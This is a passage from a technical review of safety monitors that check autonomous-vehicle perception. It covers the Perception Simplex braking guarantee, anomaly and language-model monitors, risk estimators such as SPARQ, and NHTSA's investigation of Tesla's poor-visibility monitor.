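Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives a quadratic equation, *v*² + 2*aLv* − 2*aD* = 0. Its positive solution is:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For their simulations, Bansal and colleagues assumed a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, representing the back of a saloon car. They calculated a safe speed of 17.71 metres per second (about 64 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 0.18 metres during the delay and 20.91 metres while braking, so *D* is about 21 metres.

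The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres but only 32 beams, spread over about 41 degrees. If evenly spaced, the beams would be about half a metre apart vertically at 21 metres. The researchers point out that more closely spaced beams would allow a higher speed. The same formula gives about 120 km/h for Waymo's lidar, which can detect a car-sized obstacle out to 75 metres.

The 0.01-second delay is optimistic. It covers only computing time, and the slowest measured times for the safety layer's two components add up to 0.048 seconds. With the 0.3-second delay between sensor and brakes that Kaul and colleagues assumed, the simulated car's limit falls from 64 to 56 km/h.

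Bad weather reduces the limit much further. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar range falls to a tenth of its normal value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. For the simulated car, that would mean limits of about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. The car would also have to measure visibility correctly to know which limit applied.

### Evidence from real lidar data

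To test the detector on real data, the researchers chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. After removing those too close to the sensor and those that posed no risk of collision, they had 7,565 left.

An automatic check confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of the 7,565 labeled obstacles. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place. The remaining ten involved a single vehicle, which the detector had found but split into two parts. They concluded that the detector had not missed any obstacle.

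This is good evidence that the detector works in ordinary conditions, but weaker than 7,565 independent successes would be. An object gets a new label in every frame, so a car followed for ten seconds can be counted about a hundred times. If each scene counts as one trial, 16 scenes without a miss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses something in up to about one scene in six. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves and did not report how often the detector found obstacles that weren't there.

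False detections matter because the mathematical guarantee covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The complete algorithm also reduces false detections by filtering out noise and grouping points into objects, but the detectability model does not cover these steps. Without them, the car would probably brake often for nothing, but an engineer who included them would have to show separately that they never remove a real obstacle.

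### Testing with an injected fault

The researchers tested the whole system by fault injection, using Apollo 5.0 as the main software and LGSVL as the simulator. A car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane, starting at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and one of ten distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in three set-ups, making 2,400 runs:

- Apollo drove without the safety layer.
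- The car braked from the first moment, which showed the best result that braking could achieve.
- The safety layer was active, but the researchers deleted the stationary vehicle from the list of objects that Apollo sent to it.

At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the third set-up had the same outcomes as immediate braking. This supports the formula, although only 300 of the 2,400 runs combined the injected fault with a speed below the limit. Some collisions would happen even with immediate braking, so no monitor could have prevented them. For example, a car that starts 10 metres from an obstacle at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop.

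Above the limit, the car with the injected fault crashed more often than the one that braked immediately. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why it still stopped in time in some runs. Sometimes the lidar beams happened to hit the vehicle from farther away than the guaranteed distance. Sometimes Apollo slowed the car independently of the monitor. And sometimes the simple detector reported an obstacle that did not exist, and the needless braking gave the car more time to stop for the real one. A test that measured only avoided crashes would count those false alarms as successes for the monitor.

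Fault injection suits this kind of test because the missed detection occurs in every run, at a moment the engineers choose. They can check whether the safety layer responds correctly when the main software misses an obstacle that the simple detector can find, but not how often this happens on the road. Apollo and the simple detector both use lidar, so a surface that reflects too little laser light could hide an obstacle from both. Deleting an entry from Apollo's list leaves the lidar data intact, which gives the simple detector ideal conditions.

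A follow-up study, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), inserted the fault at a later stage. The researchers recorded the driving commands of TransFuser++ on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had detected nothing. This reproduces how a missed detection affects the car's movement, but again leaves the sensor data unchanged.

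*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts faults into Apollo's sensors. It uses a tool to search for faults that lead to safety violations, and checks the tool's findings on a real car running Apollo. Such faults would be a harder test for Perception Simplex because they could affect both detectors.

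### Would it have prevented the original crashes?

Bansal and colleagues did not recreate any of the four crashes in their survey, and none of those crashes meets all the conditions of the guarantee under the simulated car's speed limit.

| Crash | Obstacle stationary | Speed below 64 km/h | Car had lidar | Main software did not report the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | No, crossing the road | No | No | Yes |
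| Tempe | No, crossing the road | No | Yes | No |
| Mountain View | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delray Beach | No, crossing the road | No | No | At least part of the time |

Better equipment could solve the problems of speed and the lack of lidar. The researchers point out that braking would make a crash less severe even above the speed limit. A car travelling at 108 km/h that starts to brake about 21 metres from an obstacle still hits it at about 87 km/h, but with a third less kinetic energy.

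The restriction to stationary obstacles is harder to remove. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, since they give it more room to stop. In the follow-up study, Bansal and colleagues argue that this makes the method suitable for divided highways, but they call crossing traffic an open problem. This is a serious gap for the crashes in their survey, because the lorries at Williston and Delray Beach were both crossing a highway. The simple detector might well have found the lorries, but the formula does not guarantee that the car would have stopped in time.

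The decision rule itself would probably have failed in the Tempe crash. Uber's software had an object on its list throughout the approach, so the safety layer would have treated the pedestrian as detected and left the main software in control.

A different kind of monitor could have responded. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues require the driving software to justify its picture of the scene by grouping lidar points into objects. A simple monitor checks that the points in each group are close together and move at similar speeds, that the groups leave no gaps in the view ahead, and that points labelled as ground are at ground level. It then checks whether any object is within the car's stopping distance, regardless of the object's type or whether the main software classifies it as a danger.

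The researchers tried this in CARLA with a scenario based on the Tempe crash, in which a bicycle crossed the road. The monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. But the driving software in this test had correctly separated the bicycle from other objects, and the changing labels played no part. The researchers did not report the lead time or the number of false alarms. The test usefully demonstrates the idea, but it does not show that the monitor would have prevented the real crash.

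The two Ford crashes of 2024 match Perception Simplex better than any of the four crashes that inspired it, because both involved a stationary car on a motorway. The Fords had no lidar. With a lidar like Waymo's, a clear view and a 0.3-second delay, a car travelling at 117 km/h would have hit the stationary vehicle at about 32 km/h.

### Needless braking and later designs

A safety layer that can override the main software can also stop the car when the main software is right. The first paper on Perception Simplex tested this with a vehicle in the next lane, starting at only 1 metre per second, and found little effect on the car's speed. In the follow-up study, Bansal and colleagues placed a harmless obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's own, and made the main software miss it. The car passed the obstacle in all ten runs without Perception Simplex, but completed the route in only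 one of ten with it. The simulation ended whenever the car came to a full stop, so in some of the other nine runs the stop might have been only a short delay.

The new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the safety layer use the lane markings detected by the main software. The safety layer brakes for an unreported obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. This raised the share of completed routes from one in ten to seven in ten. In the separate test with an obstacle in the car's own lane, both designs prevented a collision in all ten runs, while the unprotected car crashed every time.

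The improvement makes the safety layer depend partly on software that nobody can verify. The researchers prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works correctly and does not depend on obstacle detection. In TransFuser++, neither output feeds into the other, but both come from the same network and the same sensor data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both at once. If the main software missed an obstacle and also misplaced the lane markings, the safety layer might place the obstacle in the next lane and fail to brake. The researchers acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the original when both functions fail.

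They also tried letting the main software try to steer around the obstacle before the safety layer stopped the car. In a different simulator, nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. Because it did not complete the other 10, the design still needs emergency braking as a last resort.

Even a simple detector involves a tradeoff between missed obstacles and false ones. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety design for an autonomous racing car, explains that a sensitive lidar detector can make the car swerve to avoid something that appears for a fraction of a second, while a less sensitive one can miss another car. A setting between the two makes both errors less common but eliminates neither.

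Zoox's driverless taxis use a related design, a collision-checking layer that has its own perception software and can intervene if the main system's planned path is unsafe (Zoox, 2026). Because the layer checks the path instead of looking for missing objects, it could in principle respond to an obstacle that the main system had detected but misinterpreted, as in Tempe. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), the layer combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. That may help it recognise harmless objects, but a guarantee like the one for Perception Simplex would not cover the learned part.

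Zoox has not published separate figures for how many collisions this layer prevents or how often it brakes needlessly. The company's overall safety assessment uses its own method and is not an independent certification (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Zoox uses real vehicles on a closed course to test some situations that are difficult for perception, because these situations are rare in its driving logs and hard to simulate accurately.

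## Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes or dangerous errors

Comparing detectors, or adding a simpler one, requires a second source of information about the obstacle, which a car that relies on cameras alone may not have. Some monitors instead use a single image, or the activity inside the perception network, and raise an alarm when either differs too much from ordinary driving. Others ask a language model whether anything about the scene could cause the car to make a mistake. Risk-based monitors take an error that another monitor has found and estimate whether it could cause a collision.

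### Measuring unfamiliarity and uncertainty

A neural network can convert an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content. Similar images have embeddings that point in similar directions. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use this to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. Engineers store the embeddings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on from drives that went well. The monitor then compares the embedding *e* of each new image with all of them:

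*s*(*e*) = −max*ᵢ* [(*e* · *eᵢ*) / (|*e*| |*eᵢ*|)]

The expression in square brackets is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An image that exactly matches a stored one scores −1, and the score rises as the closest match gets worse.

Engineers set the alarm threshold by scoring each stored image against the others and choosing a percentile of the scores, often the 95th. About 5% of ordinary images will then exceed the threshold, which at ten frames a second means one false alarm every two seconds on average. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) scores each stored image only against images from other drives, because neighbouring frames are so alike that including them would make the threshold too low.

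Another way to measure unfamiliarity is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, usually with larger errors for images unlike those it was trained on. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) trained autoencoders on about 126,000 images from 630 ordinary scenes and set the alarm threshold with 100 other scenes. It averaged the rebuilding error over five frames, or 0.4 seconds, so that a single odd frame would be less likely to trigger an alarm.

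Uncertainty monitors examine the detector's output. The simplest ones look for low confidence, but *TRIM* points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. SCOD, a more elaborate method, estimates how weakly the training data determine the detector's output for a particular image. Both differ from checks for a camera that is dirty or blinded by glare, such as Tesla's degradation detection, because a clear image can still be unfamiliar or ambiguous.

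### Why familiar-looking scenes can still be misread

Unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of error. A detector can handle a strange scene correctly yet miss a small or partly hidden person in an ordinary one.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran a standard detector, YOLOv8, on 2,693 photographs of people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then tested whether three measures of unfamiliarity, applied to the detector's internal activity, could tell unsafe photographs from safe ones. The measures scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. They did little better than chance because the photographs that caused errors did not look unusual.

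Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor scored 92.9%. It learns from examples of the detector's failures and compares the detector's internal activity with an embedding from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. A large angle between the two suggests the detector has missed someone. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier made little difference, so most of the improvement probably came from using both networks and training on known failures.

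The detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that this monitor accepted as safe, compared with 64.3% in the full set. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The test used individual photographs, so it didn't measure lead times. It also gave the same weight to missing a person in the distance as to missing one directly ahead, so in a car the monitor could raise many alarms about errors that didn't affect driving.

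### Language models and the billboard stop sign

Some mistakes occur when familiar objects appear in unusual combinations. Tesla cars have reportedly braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck. The detector correctly identifies the stop sign or traffic light in the image, but the system wrongly treats it as an instruction to the car.

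In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues recreated both situations in CARLA. They built 16 scenarios with billboards or posters, 18 with trucks, 15 with a strange object in the next lane (such as an elephant or an aeroplane), and 20 with only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The simulated car used YOLOv8 and a simple rule-based planner, not Tesla's software, but it made the same kind of mistake, stopping in unsafe places, including in the middle of junctions and on a motorway.

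Twice a second, a separate object detector listed what was in view, with a few words of context such as "on a billboard". A language model, text-davinci-003, then answered four questions about each object:

1. Is it common to see while driving?
2. Can it influence the car's behaviour?
3. Can the car drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?

The model used these answers to classify the whole scene as normal or anomalous. The researchers compared this method with SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the detector's internal activity is from its usual range. They also tested how well each method caught ordinary detector errors, such as misclassified objects, in the 20 scenarios with nothing odd in them. For that test, they loosened the thresholds for SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance.

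| Monitor | Odd scenes detected | False alarms | Detector errors detected | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Language model, given the true list of objects | 100% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

Most of the language model's errors came from the object detector's list of objects. The detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, possibly because of CARLA's lighting. At ordinary traffic lights, the false-alarm rate reached 46%. The language model also made its own mistakes. It labeled one stop sign on a billboard normal, with the explanation that a self-driving car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Rearranging the list reversed that answer.

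As with SelfOracle's high score, the 92% is weak evidence because a single alarm while the odd object was in view counted as a detection. If an object stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, random alarms at the measured rate of 22% would catch it about 92% of the time. The result with the true list of objects is much stronger evidence, because random alarms at a rate of 8% would catch the object only about 57% of the time.

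Ronecker and colleagues scored the same set of simulated scenes frame by frame. A newer model, GPT-4o, flagged 33% of anomalous frames, with false alarms on 3% of normal frames. It flagged only 12% of the anomalous frames with billboard stop signs. Their own method, which compares the embeddings of individual objects with stored ones, flagged 44% of anomalous frames, with false alarms on 17% of normal frames. When a truck carried traffic lights, an earlier version of the method reacted to the truck itself, a Tesla Cybertruck that was absent from the stored images, rather than to the combination of truck and lights.

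For crashes in which a car misses an obstacle, the 9% matters more than the 92%. The language model did worse than random alarms raised at the same rate. It assessed whether the scene was odd but did not receive the output of the car's detector, so it could not check whether the detector had missed something.

The right response to these alarms is also unusual, because a car that has mistaken a billboard for a stop sign should keep going. If the monitor can only respond by braking, its alarm would cause the dangerous stop it was meant to prevent.

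### Making the language model fast enough

When Sinha and colleagues sent questions to GPT-4 over the internet, its step-by-step answers took 18.9 seconds on average. A car at 110 km/h travels almost 580 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, during which the car would travel about 95 metres.

Their solution splits the work between a fast monitor and a slow language model. The monitor compares embeddings about 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. If it finds something unfamiliar, it sends the scene to the language model, which determines whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses a response. Meanwhile, the car follows a path that keeps all its emergency options available for as long as the model might take to respond. In practice, the car usually slows down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner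 that did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights.

On the CARLA driving scenes, the fast monitor detected 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms when it used embeddings from the language model Mistral and the true list of objects. With embeddings taken directly from the camera image, it detected 86% at the same false-alarm rate. But the stored images included the same routes without the odd objects. When the researchers removed those routes from the store, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the monitor reacted to new streets as well as to real anomalies. The same sensitivity can make such monitors react to simulated images just because they are simulated.

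Newer work uses vision-language models, which examine the image or video directly. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies one to real driving images, which avoids the visual flaws of a simulator. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues compressed a seven-billion-parameter model so that it answered in about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than before. A different compression format reduced its recall to 10.6%, so developers need to retest a monitor after compressing it.

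*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's response as well as the scene. The paper sets out 112 situations, 42 of them based on documented incidents, with a right and a wrong response to each. In one, a fire hose lies across the road, and a car might drive over it as if it were flat debris. A vision-language model watches 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's decisive action, then states whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor compares this answer with what the car did.

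On 235 generated clips from 15 of these situations, the monitor classified 83% correctly. It caught 85 of 110 wrong responses and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 right ones. In a version of the test with hand-picked cut-off times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, the type of error that causes most of the crashes a perception monitor is supposed to prevent.

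The method typically took 47 seconds to answer and can make its comparison only after the car has acted, so in its present form it is suitable for reviewing a recreated crash but not for preventing one. In the study, extra training raised accuracy to 93.6% on test clips that were variants of the training situations, but accuracy reached only about 73% on new situations. Testing on thousands of variants of one recreated crash could similarly lead engineers to overestimate how well a monitor handles new situations.

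### Estimating whether an error is dangerous

Most perception errors do no harm, so *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a filter that ignores the harmless ones. The filter needs both the scene that perception reports and a plausible corrected version based on what another monitor has found. For example, if the radar has detected a van that the camera missed, the corrected version includes the van.

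The software then predicts many possible futures for each version, assuming that the car follows its current plan, and gives each future a danger score. If *A* is the score of a future in the reported scene and *B* is the score in the corrected scene, the relative risk is:

*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

This is the probability that the corrected scene exceeds a danger level *θ*, given that the reported scene does not. The researchers set *θ* so that a fraction *p* of the futures in the reported scene fall at or below it. A scene that already looks dangerous therefore has a higher *θ*, and the formula measures only the danger that the perception error adds. The monitor raises an alarm if *R* is above 0.9 with 90% confidence.

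With 1,000 sampled futures and *p* = 0.95, the monitor raises an alarm only if about 94% of the futures in the corrected scene are more dangerous than about 99% of those in the reported scene, after allowing for sampling error. If the missed van is parked in a side street, the two sets of scores will be nearly the same and there will be no alarm, but if it is stopped in the car's lane, almost every future in the corrected scene will be more dangerous.

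The researchers tested the method on 100 scenarios from nuPlan, a public set of real driving recordings with a simulator. They designed the scenarios by hand and inserted errors, including missed and invented obstacles, wrong speeds and wrong positions on the map. Twenty-four scenarios ended in a collision. At the best setting, the monitor raised an alarm in 22 of them and in 5 of the other 76, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 81%. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users might try to hit the car, had a recall of 96% but a precision of only 24%, the same as raising an alarm in every scenario.

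The best setting used *p* = 0.99. With that value and 1,000 samples, the formula as published could never raise an alarm, because its allowance for sampling error pushes the required share of futures above 100%. The software presumably handles this case in a way the formula does not describe.

The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision, but the median was 3.0 seconds. A warning of that length could often be enough for automatic braking. A driver needs about 3.8 seconds to take over at 64 km/h, so more than half of the alarms would have come too late for a driver to respond. Each risk estimate also took about 0.3 seconds to compute.

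These results do not show that the method can find a perception failure, because the researchers made the corrected scene from the ground truth, with small random changes such as 0.2 metres in position. On the road, another monitor would have to find the error and supply the correction.

### SPARQ: a faster check that also suggests a new plan

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARQ, a neural network that does a similar job more quickly. SPARQ uses the reported scene, the car's planned path, and the position and speed of the missed object to classify the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical.

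The researchers made the training examples from nuPlan recordings of Las Vegas:

1. They chose a scene and a random position for the perception failure.
2. If there was a road user near that position, they removed it from the reported scene. If not, they left the reported scene alone and added a road user to the corrected one.
3. A conventional planner produced possible paths using only the reported scene.
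4. A scoring program rated those paths in the corrected scene.

The score depends on seven rules ranked by importance. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. The last three concern making progress and following the route. The network learned to predict the resulting class from about 1.5 million scenes. Training took two days on one graphics card.

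The researchers compared SPARQ with three methods that assume the worst about the missed road user. Two mark every place the road user could reach and reject any plan that enters that area. The third assumes that both vehicles steer towards a collision. This table shows the results for safety-critical plans.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 72% | 92% | 42 |
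| Reachable area, constant speed | 35% | 92% | 100 |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 30% | 99% | 100 |
| Both vehicles seek a collision | 23% | 94% | 100 |

SPARQ raised far fewer false alarms at similar recall, but it missed about 8% of safety-critical plans, compared with 1% for the most cautious method. Its accuracy across all three classes was 90%.

SPARQ can also propose a corrective action. It rates about 256 possible paths in a single check that takes 0.024 seconds. If the current plan is unsafe, the car can switch to a path with a better rating. In one example, the car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle that perception had missed. In another, the car had a kerb on one side and a vehicle on the other. SPARQ rated no path safe, so it chose a risky one that left the road to get past the obstacle. The cautious methods would have allowed only a complete stop.

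The paper does not report how often the corrective paths prevented a collision. The ratings came from a program that used simple predictions, such as vehicles keeping to their lanes and pedestrians walking at constant speed, so a recall of 92% measures agreement with that program. As in the 2023 study, the researchers supplied the missed object's position and speed, so they did not measure how much errors by the monitor that finds the object would reduce SPARQ's accuracy.

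### Two hard cases

A white trailer crossing the road against a bright sky resembles the Williston crash, and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle outside a crossing resembles the Tempe crash. None of the studies reports a result for either crash, so the two middle columns of this table are inferences. The last column gives the closest test result.

| Monitor | White trailer | Pedestrian with a bicycle | Closest test result |
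|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Probably unreliable | Possible alarm if such scenes are rare in the stored data | Close to chance at predicting missed people in ordinary photographs |
| Language model | Alarm only if the trailer is in its description of the scene | May call the scene normal | Detected 9% of ordinary detector errors |
| Risk estimate | Alarm if another source locates the trailer | Alarm if another source supplies her true movement | Raised an alarm in 22 of 24 collisions, given nearly exact positions |

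Trailers and bright skies are both common. If the trailer's side blends into the sky, the image may even resemble an empty road, which is a very familiar scene. A language model that works from a list of objects could not reason about the trailer if its own detector also missed it. A vision-language model might find the trailer in the image, and current models are probably better at this than those in the 2023 and 2024 tests, but it would still have to answer within a few seconds.

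A risk estimate would almost certainly rate a trailer across the lane as dangerous, but detecting the trailer is the hard part. In a car with radar, the radar return could give the trailer's position if the software had not already discarded the signal as coming from a fixed object.

In the Tempe crash, the software detected the pedestrian but predicted her movement wrongly. An unfamiliar-input monitor might have reacted to a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, but it would not have identified what was wrong. A language model could have recognised her from a description as simple as "a person pushing a bicycle across the road". But if prompted with Elhafsi and colleagues' questions, it might have classified her as normal, because pedestrians are common and a self-driving car should be able to avoid them.

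The 2023 risk estimate fits this failure best. Its test scenarios included a pedestrian who crossed the road while detection flickered on and off, and vehicles whose speeds were wrongly estimated. SPARQ was trained only on missing road users, so it would probably need new examples. Either method would have needed a tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed, and Uber's software did not keep them. If such a tracker had supplied her path when the labels began switching rapidly, 3.8 seconds before impact, a risk estimate that took 0.3 seconds would have left enough time for automatic braking.

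## What companies and regulators found when they re-examined real crashes

Tesla and Uber have each told US investigators how newer software would have handled real crashes. Waymo has run its software in simulated versions of fatal crashes that involved human drivers. Only Tesla's analysis concerned a perception monitor, and it has the least published detail of the three.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

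Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that, despite its name, needs constant supervision. It uses only cameras to monitor the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, developed a "degradation detection system" that it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view, and to warn the driver.

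This perception monitor examines sensor input. It checks whether conditions are bad enough for a vehicle to go missing from the list of detected objects, not whether a particular vehicle is missing. It can therefore warn earlier. Suppose a car enters fog at 105 km/h and its cameras can see 60 metres ahead. A stationary vehicle comes into view about 2.1 seconds before impact, but a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond needs about 4.6 seconds to stop. An alarm triggered when the vehicle appeared would come too late for that driver, while an alarm about the fog could sound much earlier. Glare gives less notice because it can begin the moment the road turns towards the sun.

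### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after companies' mandatory crash reports revealed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the possible defect as a failure of the car's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which covers the whole driving system.

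By March 2026 NHTSA had narrowed the possible defect to the monitor, which might fail to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Such a defect is separate from unsafe driving, because a car might drive safely through fog without any warning, or warn the driver promptly and still hit something.

The number of known crashes had also grown to nine, seven from the mandatory reports or the media and two from Tesla. The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

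In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla disclosed further crashes in similar conditions in its answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are good candidates to recreate in simulation because both perception and the monitor failed, but NHTSA has not published the speeds, distances or alert times that engineers would need.

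Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result. A company that finds poor-visibility crashes by searching for its monitor's alerts will also miss the crashes in which the monitor gave no alert, which are the strongest evidence against the monitor.

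NHTSA has reduced this problem by broadening its definition of the crashes of interest. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), these included crashes in which the car had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), they also include crashes in which someone identified the poor visibility afterwards.

### What "may have affected" means

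According to NHTSA, Tesla's post-incident analysis indicated that the company's update to the monitor "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it at the time. This is the closest public example of a company testing a changed monitor against real crashes.

Neither NHTSA nor any other published source describes the method Tesla used. Tesla could have replayed recorded video through the updated monitor, which would have produced an alert time for each crash. Its engineers could instead have read the crash records and judged what the update would have done, and the two methods are not equally trustworthy.

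"Affected" is also much weaker than "prevented". It could mean that an alert came half a second earlier, that there was an alert where there had been none, or that FSD handed control back to the driver at a different time. Tesla's result therefore leaves open whether any difference in the monitor's behavior would have changed the outcome.

The other six crashes may be more informative, because Tesla had good reason to look for a benefit and apparently found none. In those six, either the updated monitor would still have missed the conditions or its alert would have come no sooner. Nine crashes are too few to give a reliable percentage for how often the update would help.

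Even the three favourable cases may overstate how well the update works. Tesla began the update the day after it reported the fatal crash, so its engineers may have designed or tuned it with some of these crashes in mind. A monitor adjusted until it responds to a known crash will respond when tested on that crash, but may do no better than before on new ones. There is also no published figure for the update's false alarms, which matters because Tesla could have "affected" all nine crashes by setting the alert to sound in any sunlight.

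NHTSA was not satisfied with the result, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the evidence raised concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The new stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

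Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over 'Full-Self Driving'* (2026) notes that the probe's upgrade could provide the basis for a recall. An earlier engineering analysis of Tesla's Autopilot preceded a recall in December 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in that recall that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

### The evidence that would settle it

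On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. Many are for information an outsider would need to judge whether a monitor works. This table lists the most relevant requests and their deadlines, some of which NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended.

| Evidence requested | What it would show | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an obscured view to recognition, and from recognition to an alert | How much of the available time the monitor uses up | 12 August |
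| Greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | How bad conditions must be before a warning is necessary | 12 August |
| True and false positives and negatives, with the thresholds | How often the monitor is wrong, and in which direction | 12 August |
| Size of the training and test data, with the number of fog, glare and dust examples | Whether the monitor had enough examples to learn from | 12 August |
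| Alerts, impact speed, logs and video for each crash | What happened in each case | 23 September |
| All tests and simulations related to the possible defect | How Tesla reached its own conclusions | 23 September |
| Every driver alert, with the confidence level that triggers it | What the driver would have seen or heard | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility | Whether fewer false alarms meant more misses | 23 September |

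The time intervals matter because delays add up. Suppose glare begins six seconds before a car would reach a stationary vehicle. If the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the glare and 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, the driver has 4 seconds left. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond could stop in time from 64 km/h, which needs 3.8 seconds including the response, but not from 105 km/h. An average recognition time would not reveal this, so engineers also need the spread of times and the conditions that cause the longest ones.

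For each crash, NHTSA wants the time between the last poor-visibility alert and the impact. This interval can be misleading. If the monitor warned the driver 12 seconds before impact and again 1 second before, the interval is 1 second, which makes the monitor look late. If its only alert came ten minutes earlier, in a different patch of fog, the interval is long even though the alert had nothing to do with the crash. It would be better to measure from the first alert after the view deteriorated, which the logs NHTSA requested should contain.

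NHTSA asked for counts of false positives, but these presumably come from labelled test data and so do not give a rate for ordinary driving. It also asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could be used to calculate false alarms per kilometre if Tesla logs every alert and can tell which were unnecessary.

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the accompanying chime. It asked whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise the need to take over. Without the chime, the alert cannot reach a driver who is looking away from the screen. The monitor could therefore detect fog as early as it did before the change but prevent fewer crashes. A test that records only when the alarm went off would not show this difference.

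NHTSA also asked for simulated recreations of what each car's screen would have shown just before and during the crash, and for drawings of FSD's planned path. These would help show whether the original software had missed the vehicle ahead, or had detected it and then failed in prediction or planning. They would not test new software in the same crash.

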